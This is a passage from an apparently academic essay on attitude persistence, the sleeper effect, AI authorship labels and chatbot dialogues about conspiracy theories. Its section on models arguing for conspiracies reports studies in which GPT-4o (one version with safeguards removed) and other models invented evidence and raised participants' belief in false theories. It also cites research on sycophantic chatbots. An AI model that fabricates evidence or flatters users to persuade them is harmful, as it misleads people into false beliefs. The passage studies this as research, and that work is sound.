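Curtis Haugtvedt and Richard Petty published a more deliberate test in 1992. They compared people high and low in need for cognition, or how much a person enjoys thinking, using messages that combined good arguments with favourable cues. The first group could be persuaded by the arguments and the second by the cues, so both could reach the same attitude for different reasons. In one experiment, both groups liked a telephone answering machine about equally right after seeing an advertisement for it, but two days later the attitudes of the people high in need for cognition had lasted better.

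Their second experiment tested resistance to persuasion. People high and low in need for cognition read two opposing messages, one after the other, about the safety of a food additive. The first message persuaded both groups to a similar degree, but the second moved the people low in need for cognition further back. This is good evidence for the seventh postulate because the similar attitudes after the first message rule out the simplest alternative explanation, that one group had been more persuaded to begin with.

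The weakness is that the researchers did not control who would think hard. People who enjoy thinking may keep thinking about an answering machine for two days after seeing the advertisement, and they may be better at finding objections to a second message however much they thought about the first. Either tendency would produce the same results, even if thinking during the first message had no lasting effect. Chaiken's experiment avoids this problem because she randomly assigned students to expect a discussion or not, but the groups she compared started at the same level only by luck.

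*Persuasive Communication of Risk Information*, a field experiment on hazard warnings, also found that need for cognition was related to how long attitudes lasted. The link between attitudes and intentions varied with need for cognition too, which bears on the postulate's claim about behaviour. Priester, Godek and colleagues (2004) reviewed the broader research and concluded that attitudes people form thoughtfully are more likely to guide what they do.

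### Cues that last

Advertisers often face an audience that hardly cares about the product, so they want to know whether cues can produce lasting attitudes. Sengupta, Goodstein and Boninger (1997), in *All Cues Are Not Created Equal*, compared cues related to the product with unrelated cues among people who were paying little attention. Both kinds produced similar attitudes at first, but only the related cues produced attitudes that lasted.

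A likely explanation is that the product later reminds people of a related cue. Someone who liked an advertisement for tennis shoes because a tennis player wore them may think of him when she next sees the shoes. If the advertisement had shown a popular actor instead, the shoes would be less likely to remind her of the actor. This fits the memory part of Petty and Cacioppo's explanation quite well, since a link to the topic helps the attitude last. But the link comes from the choice of cue, and she could have acquired it without examining any arguments.

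Repetition can change an attitude without any argument, either when something pleasant or unpleasant repeatedly accompanies an object (conditioning) or when people simply encounter the object often (mere exposure). In one experiment Petty and Cacioppo cite, researchers flashed polygons too briefly for people to notice them, so there was no argument to consider. Petty and Cacioppo concede that cue-based attitudes may become as persistent and as easy to recall as argument-based ones, although this should take more exposures to the message and the cue. Campaigns can provide those exposures through posters and repeated advertisements. Petty and Cacioppo also describe how a cue can lead to careful thought later. Once people have bought a product or voted for a candidate because of a cue, the matter concerns them more and they know more about it, so they may examine later information closely. Their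 attitude may then last because of this later thinking.

Research on repetition and belief gives some idea of how long cue-based persuasion lasts. People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have encountered it before, which is known as the illusory truth effect. If this happens because they forget where they encountered the statement and credit it to a better source, the effect should grow with time, but if it happens because a recently repeated statement feels familiar or easy to process, the effect should shrink. *The Trajectory of Truth* tested delays of up to a month and found the effect at every delay, though it was smaller at longer ones. Few results cover long delays. A 2026 meta-analysis, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, sorted 361 results by delay, of which 273 came from tests within a day and only 41 from delays of more than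 a week.

These results make it harder to infer which route produced a lasting attitude. They don't refute the seventh postulate, which compares people persuaded equally by the same message through different routes.

### When a message gains force with time

During the Second World War, Carl Hovland and his colleagues showed American soldiers an army propaganda film and measured its effect on their opinions either five days or nine weeks later. The effect was larger after nine weeks. Hovland called this delayed increase the sleeper effect. He suspected that soldiers had at first discounted the film because of who made it, and had then forgotten the source.

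Later experiments by Hovland's group complicated the explanation, because people whose opinions had shifted in this way could still name the untrustworthy source when asked. Hovland and Walter Weiss suggested in 1951 that people stop connecting the message with its source. A reader may remember that a newspaper is unreliable and that a certain drug is safe, without remembering that she got the idea about the drug from that newspaper.

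Researchers then had trouble reproducing the effect, and one review in 1973 concluded that they might as well give up on it. Part of the difficulty was that they used the same name for different results. In a relative sleeper effect, persuasion by a distrusted source fades less than persuasion by a trusted one. Only in an absolute sleeper effect does persuasion increase over time, beyond any change among people who never received the message. An increase does not count if the message first pushed people away from its conclusion and they later returned to their old opinion.

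Pratkanis, Greenwald and colleagues (1988) ran a long series of experiments to find the conditions that produce the sleeper effect. It appeared mostly when people learned that the source was unreliable after reading the message, not before. They proposed that the message and the warning about its source push in opposite directions and fade at different speeds. Suppose, for illustration, that the message is worth +4 points and the warning −4, so that at first the reader's view doesn't change. If after six weeks the message keeps half its force and the warning only a quarter, they are worth +2 and −1, and the reader has moved one point towards a claim she had rejected. *Persuasion and attitude change*, a chapter in an online textbook, adds that people had to note the important arguments and to rate the source's trustworthiness straight after the warning. It concludes that the effect is real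 but not robust.

*The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) pooled the available experiments. People who had received a discrediting cue became more persuaded over time when both the arguments and the cue had made a strong first impression. The increase was larger when the cue came after the message, and when people had more ability or motivation to think about the message. The last result makes sense, since a message cannot regain its force later if nobody took it in. Chaiken found no sign of a sleeper effect in her experiment, where students learned that the administrator was unlikeable before they read his arguments. She had suggested that the source would usually affect people who care a lot too little for the effect to occur, except perhaps when they learned about the source after thinking about the content.

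So careful readers seem to be more open to this kind of delayed persuasion, which is evidence against treating lasting change as a sign of good reasoning. Whether it is a failure of reason depends on the arguments. If anyone can check an argument, a reader who discounts it because she distrusts the speaker gives it less weight than it deserves, and her opinion may become more accurate once she no longer connects the argument with him. But the Duke argument for final exams rests on figures that readers can't check. If they learn that its author invents statistics, they have an excellent reason to ignore the figures, and someone who is persuaded six weeks later has lost track of that reason without learning anything that supports the figures.

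*Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* applies the same idea to labels that mark false news articles as disputed. It reports that these warnings help briefly, but that partisan bias returns with time. A reader who sees the story again without its label may not remember that anyone disputed it.

The sleeper effect can also benefit a trusted source whose arguments are weak. In *How people can become persuaded by weak messages presented by credible communicators*, Albarracín, Kumkale and Poyner-Del Vento (2017) showed 215 students advertisements for an invented campus political party. Some saw credible candidates with weak proposals, such as a camera in the registrar's office to show students how long the queue was. The others saw candidates who weren't credible with strong proposals, such as more pay for students in campus jobs. The students rated the party, then answered questions about either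 the proposals or the candidates. They spent about 45 minutes on other tasks before the researchers measured their attitudes again.

Students became more favourable to the party with weak proposals if their questions had drawn attention to its credible candidates, and to the party with unreliable candidates if their questions had drawn attention to its strong proposals. Both increases were associated with what students recalled better at the second measurement, and a third experiment found the same pattern with a different topic and a delay of two weeks. These results suggest that lasting attitudes depend on what people remember, whether or not it is an argument, and that a few questions after the message can influence whether they remember the proposals or the people behind them.

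### From a lasting attitude back to its cause

Inferring from a lasting change in belief that people reasoned takes two steps. The first goes from the lasting change to careful thinking, and the second from careful thinking to reasoning. People may make this inference when, for instance, conversations with a chatbot reduce belief in a conspiracy theory for two months, or shift political opinions for one.

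How well the first step works depends partly on how common cue-based persuasion is. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that 80 per cent of the changes people make by weighing arguments last a month, compared with 40 per cent of those they make because of a cue. If both kinds are equally common at the start, two thirds of the lasting changes came from arguments. But if only 20 of every 100 changes came from arguments, 16 of those last, along with 32 of the 80 that came from cues. Two thirds of the lasting changes then came from cues, even though the seventh postulate is true. Researchers can avoid this problem in an experiment by asking people to list their thoughts at the time, but outside experiments they rarely know how common each kind was at the start.

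The second step is weaker because, in the ELM, biased elaboration also belongs to the central route, and the memory explanation applies to it just as well. The students who found faults only in the capital punishment study they disliked were also recalling what they knew and linking new points to it. Someone who spends an evening thinking up excuses for a decision will probably remember them for a long time. Petty and Cacioppo expect a well-prepared student's exam answers to last longer and be correct more often than those of a student who guesses from the position of the answers. That seems reasonable if the student learned from a sound textbook, but a student who learned from a wrong one will remember the wrong answers just as firmly.

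A change in attitude that fades may still have come from reasoning, because people can forget the reasons that convinced them. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* reports experiments where people read a text designed to protect them against a misleading petition about climate science. The researchers showed them the petition immediately, about ten days later or about thirty days later, and gave some of them the text again in between. Boosters that strengthened memory made the protection last longer.

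Resistance to opposing messages is an even less certain sign of reasoning. A person who responds to reasons should be harder to move with a poor objection than with a good one. Someone who resists both equally has a durable attitude, but she may have stopped weighing objections. Researchers could test this by persuading people with a message, waiting a few weeks and then randomly giving them either a strong or a weak reply, judged by the quality of its reasoning. They could also tell some people that a key piece of evidence in the first message was false. If the attitude had rested on that evidence, it should weaken, unless people had found another reason to keep it. If researchers measured only whether the attitude was still there, they would count the person who takes the correction into account as less durably persuaded than the person who ignores it.

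## Experiments with AI labels: authorship by a machine as a cue

The sources in the experiments so far were people and organisations, such as a national commission, a discount chain and a likeable administrator. Now that chatbots write persuasive text, researchers also study how readers respond when they learn that a machine wrote it. Their experiments test the second claim, that relying on cues bypasses reason, with a cue that some people take as a recommendation and others as a warning.

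### The machine heuristic

The machine heuristic, the rule of thumb that machines are more accurate, objective or impartial than people, goes back to a 2008 chapter by the communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar on how features of technology affect credibility. Sundar suggested that readers who see that a computer selected a news story may assume the choice was unbiased, since computers have no opinions to promote. In 2019 he and Jinyoung Kim tested the idea with 160 people who booked flights through an online agent. People were more willing to give their credit card details to a machine agent than to a human one, especially if they already believed in the rule. This belief made no difference to how they treated the human agent, so it was probably not just a sign of a trusting character.

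In *Machine heuristic*, Yang and Sundar (2024) developed a seven-item scale to measure how strongly a person holds the rule. They drew up candidate items partly from an open-ended survey of 270 people, then gave the items to 448 people to see which answers went together. They also identified six sets of words that describe how people see machines: expert, efficient, rigid, superfluous, fair and complex. The paper's three studies had 1,129 participants in total.

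The word "rigid" suggests an opposite rule, that machines lack judgement or feeling. The same person can hold both rules and apply them to different tasks. Chiara Longoni and Luca Cian found in 2022 that people preferred a machine's recommendation when practical qualities mattered and a person's when pleasure mattered. An AI label may therefore make some messages more persuasive and others less so.

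### Changing only the stated author

Researchers isolate the effect of a label by giving everyone the same text and changing only what they say about its author. Comparing texts by machines with texts by people doesn't isolate that effect, because the texts themselves also differ. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled seven studies that made this comparison, with 17,422 participants. The average difference in persuasiveness was 0.02 standard deviations, although results varied widely between studies. This suggests that the language models were about as persuasive as people.

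An earlier meta-analysis by Huang and Wang covered 121 experiments and 53,977 people. According to *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, they found that AI and human communicators had similar effects on attitudes and behaviour, but that AI was less effective at changing intentions. These averages could hide settings where an AI label makes a message more or less persuasive.

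Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, used identical texts. In July 2024 they recruited 1,725 Americans through the survey platform Prolific and kept the 1,601 who passed an attention check. Each person read a short message about one of four policy issues, such as whether colleges should pay their athletes. The researchers chose issues that few people have firm views on, to leave room for persuasion. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote all the messages, and the researchers corrected the factual errors.

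In an experiment reported in a 2025 preprint, Gallegos and colleagues told one group that a policy message was "generated by an expert AI model trained in U.S. policy" and another that a policy expert had written it. They told a third group nothing about the author. The labels were prominent. According to the appendix, people chose a number from one to ten to pick "their" model or expert, then saw the message introduced as coming from, say, expert AI model #3. They also ticked a box to confirm that they had read it carefully. The table shows how much people's support for the policy rose and how they rated the message, all on scales from 0 to 100.

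| Stated author | Rise in support | Accuracy of the message | Willingness to share it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert AI model | 9.44 | 63.49 | 43.93 |
| Human policy expert | 10.73 | 64.75 | 45.66 |
| Not stated | 9.35 | 63.86 | 45.61 |

None of the differences was significant. After adjustment for people's earlier support and the policy they read about, support was 1.04 points lower with the AI label than with the human label, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.89 points lower to 0.80 higher. The experiment therefore can't rule out a modest penalty for the AI label, since 2.89 points is nearly a third of the average rise in support. The comparison with no label is more relevant to a labelling law. Support was 0.11 points higher with the AI label than with no label, with an interval from 1.73 lower to 1.96 higher.

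Few people seem to have rejected the labels. In the AI group, 94.6 per cent passed a check on who they thought wrote the message, compared with 89.3 per cent in the human group. The check was lenient, because people also passed if they said they hadn't questioned the authorship until the researchers asked. When those who failed were excluded, the gap between the AI and human labels grew to 1.82 points, just short of significance (p = 0.063). In the group with no label, 31 per cent already thought an AI had written the message, which would shrink any difference between that group and the AI group.

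The content of the messages may also explain why the label had so little effect. The researchers had asked GPT-4o for expert sources and a quotation. The message about athletes, for example, takes its revenue figure from the NCAA, the body that runs American college sport. It also cites a study by Drexel University and a players' association, and quotes a well-known basketball analyst. Readers looking for a source to trust could therefore find several in the text, whoever had written it.

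Other experiments have found that people think less of a text when it has an AI label. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes one in which people judged arguments labelled as AI-written less persuasive than identical arguments labelled as human-written, especially when the human was supposedly an expert. In a German study of flu vaccination that SciComm Bites summarises, people rated arguments lowest for strength and correctness when the label named ChatGPT. But people can think less of a text and still be persuaded by it. Gallegos and colleagues point to research showing that ratings of a political message's quality don't necessarily match its effect on attitudes. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports that labels lowered perceived accuracy but had limited effects beyond that.

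### Careful readers and hurried ones

An AI label that has no effect on careful readers may still sway people who are in a hurry. Similarly, if Petty and colleagues had tested only the Missouri students who expected to take the exam soon, they might have concluded that the Carnegie name makes no difference to anyone.

The participants in the labelling experiment had some reason to read carefully, because the text was short, they were paid, and they had to say that they had read it properly. Someone who comes across the same text while scrolling on a phone has less reason to do so. On the other hand, many participants probably had little at stake in drug imports or athletes' pay, which in the ELM should have made the label matter more. Everyone who read about a given policy read the same message, so we can't compare responses to strong and weak arguments to tell how hard they were thinking.

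Collins and colleagues list five roles that a source can play in the current ELM. Three of them lead to different predictions for an AI label that readers distrust.

| What the label does | Strong arguments | Weak arguments | Who should show the largest effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acts as a negative cue | Less agreement | Less agreement | People who are thinking little |
| Biases thinking against the text | Less agreement | Less agreement | Careful readers, if the arguments are ambiguous |
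| Prompts even-handed scrutiny | More agreement | Less agreement | People who would otherwise have thought little |

If all the arguments in an experiment are fairly good, a label could increase agreement by making people examine them and reduce it by the same amount through distrust. Average agreement would then not change, even though the label had influenced many readers. To detect this, researchers would have to vary the label, the strength of the arguments and the readers' involvement in the same experiment. The studies here cover only parts of that design.

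Ji and Zhang's study comes closest to testing the role of argument strength. According to the review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, they found that the label "AI-written" made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, and that strong arguments partly made up for this. That would fit the label acting as a negative cue that competes with the arguments, but the result doesn't show whether the label mattered less to people who were thinking harder.

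Evidence is mixed on whether AI labels prompt scrutiny. In *Human or machine?*, a study of people correcting translations, texts labelled as AI-written scored 12.35 out of 15 for quality, against 13.67 for texts labelled as human-written. The AI-labelled texts also received more revisions, about 7.5 against 6.4. The extra revisions suggest closer reading, though people may also change more because they expect more mistakes. By contrast, in *The disclosure dilemma* (2025), an experiment with 1,500 people on public health messages, people found a message less credible and retained 17 per cent less information when told at the start that AI had helped to create it. This is possibly because they paid less attention to the message, whereas supporters of labels hope people will pay more.

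### Conversations with a labelled partner

A conversation forces people to respond to what their partner says, so they can hardly avoid thinking about the content. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) told some of their 955 participants that they would talk to an AI and others that they would talk to an "expert". Everyone actually talked to GPT-4o, which argued for two rounds against a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief they held. Confidence fell by about 10 points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and 5 for other beliefs. Neither the label nor a more human style of writing made a significant difference.

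The researchers had not said that the expert was human. Of the people who were told about an expert, 45 per cent later wrote something showing that they thought their partner was a person, and 21 per cent suspected an AI. The rest wrote too little to tell. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result. Boissin and colleagues also report odds of more than 500,000 to one in favour of a statistical model without the label or the writing style. The rival model had six extra terms, so the odds measure the evidence against all six together, not against the label alone.

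Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) got a different result with COVID-19 conspiracy theories in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*. They had expected the AI label to help, partly because of the machine heuristic and partly because they thought people would worry less about losing face in front of a machine. Confidence in the theories fell by 7 points when people knew they were talking to an AI, but by nearly twice as much when they believed they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. People also rated the AI partner as less neutral than the supposedly human one.

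Within the AI group, people who held the machine heuristic more strongly did change their minds more (a correlation of 0.33). But Ballot and colleagues measured the heuristic after the conversation, so a persuasive chatbot may have improved people's opinion of machines. They also excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human. These people resembled the others in age, education and initial belief, but people who doubt what an experimenter tells them may also be harder to persuade. Removing them only from the human-label group could exaggerate the advantage of the human label.

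Ballot and colleagues suggest that their result differs from Boissin's because people have become warier of chatbots and because health matters more to them than most conspiracy theories do. Under the ELM, though, greater relevance should usually weaken a source's effect. Ballot and colleagues reply that people who care about an issue may consider the source as well as the arguments because they want a more accurate answer, which would be careful processing rather than a shortcut. That is possible, but neither team randomly assigned people to more and less relevant topics, and the supposed partners also differed, so comparing the two experiments can't show whether relevance explains the different results.

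DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) provide better evidence of how people respond to a source they distrust, in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*. They asked 2,144 Americans to talk to ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Before the conversation, some read a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. The strongest version, which added a photograph of OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party, reduced the change in belief by 28 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 16 to 40).

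In the transcripts, people who saw the strongest warning wrote more and argued more, and there was little sign that they were more dismissive. If they had treated the warning as a shortcut, they might have put less effort into the conversation. Their behavior looks more like biased thinking than reliance on a simple cue. Even-handed scrutiny is less likely, because ChatGPT was defending positions that most academic economists accept. If its arguments were good, examining them closely should have made them more persuasive. The warning also went far beyond an AI label, since everyone already knew they were talking to ChatGPT.

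### When trusting a machine is reasonable

Someone who accepts a calculator's answer to a long multiplication without checking it is relying on a machine's authority. This is sensible because calculators have an excellent record at multiplication. If she trusts a chatbot's list of court cases just as readily, she is following the same rule, but she is making a mistake because she has no evidence that the chatbot gets such lists right.

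The machine heuristic can therefore be reasoning from a false premise, much as Kruglanski and Thompson would describe it. Ballot and colleagues doubt that the rule applies to chatbots, since researchers established it with older technology such as systems that recommend news. A person may have learned the rule from machines that deserved her trust and extended it to one that does not. She would then be much like the Iowa students who believed the computer's fake analysis of their thoughts.

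So relying on the cue does not by itself bypass reason, and the second claim does not hold in general. The claim is more plausible when someone keeps deferring to a system after repeatedly seeing it fail at the same task, because their trust no longer depends on the system's record, which is what would have to justify that trust.

Ignoring an AI label can also be reasonable. *Labeling AI-generated media online*, by Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues, reports that labels on AI-generated images lowered belief in the claims the images implied, by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations in two experiments. A photograph is evidence of an event partly because a camera was there, so learning that an image is AI-generated removes much of its value as evidence. The NCAA's revenue, however, is the same whether a person or a machine reports it. Either could make up a figure, but Gallegos and colleagues had already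 corrected the errors in their messages, so readers lost little by ignoring the AI label. With unchecked output, they might have accepted an invented figure.

### What a disclosure label can do

Readers learn from an "AI-generated" label how a text was produced, which may matter to them even if it doesn't change their opinion of a policy. They still don't know whether the figures are right, how reliable the system is on that subject, or who asked it to argue for one side.

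*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) compared two notices shown to people while a chatbot tried to persuade them about a policy. A notice saying that they were dealing with an AI did not make it less persuasive, but persuasion fell by 6.8 points when the notice also disclosed that the chatbot was meant to persuade them and how it would do so. People who saw the longer notice also showed more awareness of persuasion tactics, and leaving the conversation early did not explain the effect. Knowing a speaker's purpose is a good reason to examine what he leaves out. The experiment doesn't show whether people used the information that way, because testing this would require comparing their responses to good and bad arguments.

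*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested warnings about chatbots that tell users what they want to hear. A plain AI label changed neither people's view of the chatbot nor its influence on them. Labels that described the flattery and its effects changed how people saw the chatbot, but did not reliably make them less susceptible to its advice. This may be because people accept such a warning as true of others but doubt that it applies to them.

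A label also has to be noticed and believed. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence With Youth Codesign to Create Vaping Awareness Advertisements*, a trial of advertisements for young people, a quarter of participants failed the check on the source label. A false label may be worse than none. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) found that people could tell an expert's advice from an AI's by the writing style, so correct labels added little, and it warns that incorrect ones could lead people to base their trust on the wrong source. Labelling rules could create a similar problem if only honest publishers follow them, because readers may take a missing label as a sign that a person wrote the text.

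## Chatbot conversations about conspiracy theories

In the labelling experiment by Boissin and colleagues, the chatbot weakened belief in conspiracy theories regardless of what people thought they were talking to, which suggests that something else in the conversation produced the effect. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had introduced this kind of experiment a year earlier in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, and they attributed the effect to the evidence the chatbot presented.

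Many psychologists had explained belief in conspiracy theories by the needs it satisfies, such as the need to feel certain or unique. On that view, facts should make little difference to a believer. Costello and colleagues suspected that earlier corrections had failed because they didn't address the particular evidence each believer had in mind.

In one study, Americans recruited online described a conspiracy theory they found credible and explained what had convinced them. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo condensed each answer into one sentence, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The analysis covered only those who gave it at least 50. About 60 per cent of participants then discussed their theory with GPT-4 Turbo, which had been given their evidence and told to talk them out of the belief. The rest, the control group, talked to it about the American medical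 system, firefighters, or whether they preferred cats or dogs. The conversations had three rounds and took 8.4 minutes on average.

In the first experiment, with 774 people, belief fell by 16.8 points more among those who discussed their theory with the chatbot than in the control group (95 per cent confidence interval 13.8 to 19.7). In the second experiment, the difference was 12.3 points. Relative to its original level, belief fell by about 21 per cent in the first experiment and 19 per cent in the second, against 1 and 3 per cent in the control groups. The control groups had also written out their theory and their evidence, so putting a belief into words can't explain much of the change.

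Costello and colleagues contacted people from the first experiment again after ten days and two months, and found no significant return to the old belief. About 14 per cent did not complete the follow-up. Even if all of them had returned to their original level of belief, the difference from the control group would still have been 12.7 points.

A professional fact-checker examined 128 claims that the model had made in a selection of conversations and rated 127 true and one misleading. A few people (1.2 per cent) had named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret programme of experiments on people. Their belief did not fall significantly, and their results differed reliably from everyone else's. They seem to have responded to the truth, but the difference may instead have come from the model, because GPT-4 Turbo had little accurate material to use against MK Ultra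 and may simply have agreed that it happened.

In 2026 the journal *Science* published Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, which described problems with the paper behind these figures. The researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. They told the journal that a corrected analysis matched the original in direction, statistical significance and approximate size. The corrected data that Costello, Pennycook and Rand posted in September 2026 include 2,044 believers in the main analyses, down from 2,190 in the original paper, and the summary still reports a fall in belief of about 20 per cent that lasted two months. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students have reproduced the results in two independent experiments, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that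 found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. The exact numbers may change slightly, but the basic effect seems sound.

### Which ingredient does the work

These conversations contain facts, politeness, confident prose and attention to what the person wrote. *Just the facts* (2025), by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, varied such features across eight versions of the conversation, with 1,297 people. Belief still fell when people knew that the AI was trying to change their minds, and when they were told to debate it. It also fell when the AI kept its answers short, and when it offered facts without otherwise trying to persuade. The effect disappeared only when the AI was told to persuade people without presenting any counterevidence.

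Rapport seems to matter little. David Rand told Nieman Lab, in *An AI chatbot helped Americans who believe in conspiracy theories* (2024), that the conversations worked just as well in a follow-up where the model left out friendly remarks and only presented facts. Boissin and colleagues did not find that the effect was significantly smaller when people believed they were talking to a human expert. This counts against an explanation from the psychologist Annie Duke, reported in Nautilus, that people might be more open-minded with a machine because talking to it doesn't threaten their identity as an argument with a person would.

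The best reason to think that the evidence persuades people is that the effect was missing when the chatbot gave no counterevidence, but this doesn't show how the evidence persuades them. A believer who reads that engineers tested a steel beam at a certain temperature may weigh what the test implies about a collapsed building, or may just conclude that the model is well informed. Taking out the evidence removes both the reasons and the impression of expertise. The short answers are some evidence against the second possibility, because they leave less room to show expertise, but even a short answer can contain a precise figure. A better comparison would keep the number of technical facts the same and change whether they were relevant to the theory.

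The other results from *Just the facts* support the same conclusion but don't settle it. Of the model's tactics, only those based on reasoning statistically accounted for the changes in belief, and people who felt persuaded mostly credited the evidence. But the tactics describe the model's messages rather than how people processed them, and the experiments on distraction and mood suggested that people can't always tell what persuaded them. Belief also fell further among people who scored higher on actively open-minded thinking, a willingness to consider evidence against one's own views. They may have examined the arguments more carefully, or just been more willing to change their minds.

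In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested whether a list of facts reduces belief as much as a conversation does. In the days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, some Democrats believed that it was staged and some Republicans that it was an inside job. The experiment assigned 789 people with such beliefs to discuss them with a chatbot, read a fact sheet of fifteen items about the shooting, all with citations, or chat about something irrelevant. Those who discussed their beliefs ended up believing the theories less than either other group, by 0.38 standard deviations. The researchers ran a second experiment after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, which brought the total to 1,514 participants, according to New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy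 theories*.

The conversation's likely advantage is that it dealt with each person's own reasons. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, used a different model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and found that the specific claims people believed varied widely, so a fixed list will miss most of them. But a conversation also lasts longer and requires people to reply. With such a recent event, the model often had no decisive fact to offer, and it was instructed to admit this and ask questions that would make people examine their own reasoning. Researchers could separate tailoring from participation by having some people read someone else's conversation about the same event. If being answered is what matters, these readers should change their minds less than people who had the conversation themselves, even with the same facts, and least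 of all when the other person's reasons differed from their own.

### The central-route reading

Costello, Pennycook and Rand interpreted their 2024 results as persuasion through the central route. The change lasted, spread to other conspiracy theories, and affected what people intended to do, such as unfollowing accounts that promoted the theory. The researchers thought this suggested that people had "seriously considered and internalized" the arguments.

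A lasting change in belief is weak evidence that someone thought carefully, as the work on related cues and repetition showed, and even careful thought doesn't tell us much about whether the reasoning was good. In the first experiment, average belief in fifteen well-known theories that people had not discussed also fell by about 3 points, and most of that fall remained two months later. This is odd, because evidence about how a building collapsed is no reason to doubt a theory about the drug trade. Believers may have drawn a general lesson, for example that impressive claims on the internet often have a dull explanation. Or the conversation may have left them in a more sceptical frame of mind, which would affect all their ratings even if they had not thought about any of the other theories.

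Few researchers have applied the usual tests of the central route to these conversations. They could distract half the people while varying the strength of the model's arguments, or use thought listing. The transcripts record what people typed to the model, but a polite "good point" doesn't show whether the person followed the argument. Costello and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the process of persuasion was unusually hard to confirm because every conversation was different and mixed argument with social cues.

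### When the model argues for the conspiracy

The conversations described so far all moved people towards more accurate beliefs. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which a model argued either for or against a conspiracy theory. The 3,996 American participants each named a theory they were unsure about, with a rating strictly between 25 and 75, and then discussed it with the model. Starting from uncertainty made the comparison fair, because committed believers and sceptics differ in many other ways. A later fact-check classed 91 per cent of the theories as false and 2 per cent as true.

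The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o from which the researchers had removed the safeguards, and the second used the standard version. In both, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence. In the third, the model had to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The fourth went back to allowing invention and compared four newer models. The table gives the average change in belief, in points out of 100, and the share of the model's checked claims that were false when it promoted a theory. (The checking was automatic, by another AI model with access to the web.)

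| Model and instructions | Rise when promoting | Fall when debunking | False claims when promoting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, accurate claims only | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

In the first two experiments, promoting and debunking conspiracy theories did not differ significantly in effectiveness. Among the newer models, debunking was more effective than promoting with Gemini, but less effective with Claude and Grok. The results therefore gave no consistent evidence that people are harder to mislead than to inform.

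GPT-5.2, the fourth of the newer models, is missing from the table because it mostly refused to promote the theory. It tried in only 21 per cent of the conversations where it was instructed to, and in most of the others it argued against the theory. Belief in the theory fell by 14 points on average among the people it was instructed to mislead.

One participant in the second experiment thought there was a 49 per cent chance that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. After GPT-4o presented invented evidence for this, the participant was 99 per cent sure and wrote about standing up to people in power.

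People also preferred the misleading model. In the first experiment, they rated the strength of its arguments 4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84 for the debunking model, and scored it about a point higher out of ten for giving them new information. They found it more collaborative but no more biased, and their trust in AI rose more after talking to it. Costello and colleagues suggest that people had picked theories they found partly credible, so a debunking model was bound to challenge their judgement while a promoting model flattered it. Whatever the reason, judging a conversation by how strong and informative it felt would not have protected people from the misleading model.

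In the first experiment, large changes in belief were more common when the model debunked a theory than when it promoted one, which the averages do not show. When the model debunked their theory, 16 per cent of people moved at least 40 points, compared with 7 per cent when it promoted the theory. Costello and colleagues interpret this as a possible advantage for the truth when people change their minds completely. Part of the difference may come from the scale. The average starting point was 55, so people had more room on average to move down than up, and anyone who began above 60 could not rise by 40 points.

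### Taking evidence back

After a conversation that promoted a theory, the researchers told people that the AI had probably given them false information. A fresh copy of GPT-4o then rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19 points and left people about 6 points below where they had started. The person who had become 99 per cent sure about the aircraft ended at 10 per cent.

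That is what we would expect if people had been reasoning from the evidence. Areni's formula for the effect of data on a claim shows why. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a reader thinks the aircraft theory is 90 per cent likely if the laboratory reports the model described are real, and 50 per cent likely if they aren't. If she is 80 per cent sure they are real, her confidence in the theory should be 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 82 per cent. If she learns that the reports don't exist, it should return to 50 per cent. It could reasonably fall further, because a theory whose best supporters have to make up their evidence probably lacks good evidence. The rebuttals may also have given her new reasons to doubt it.

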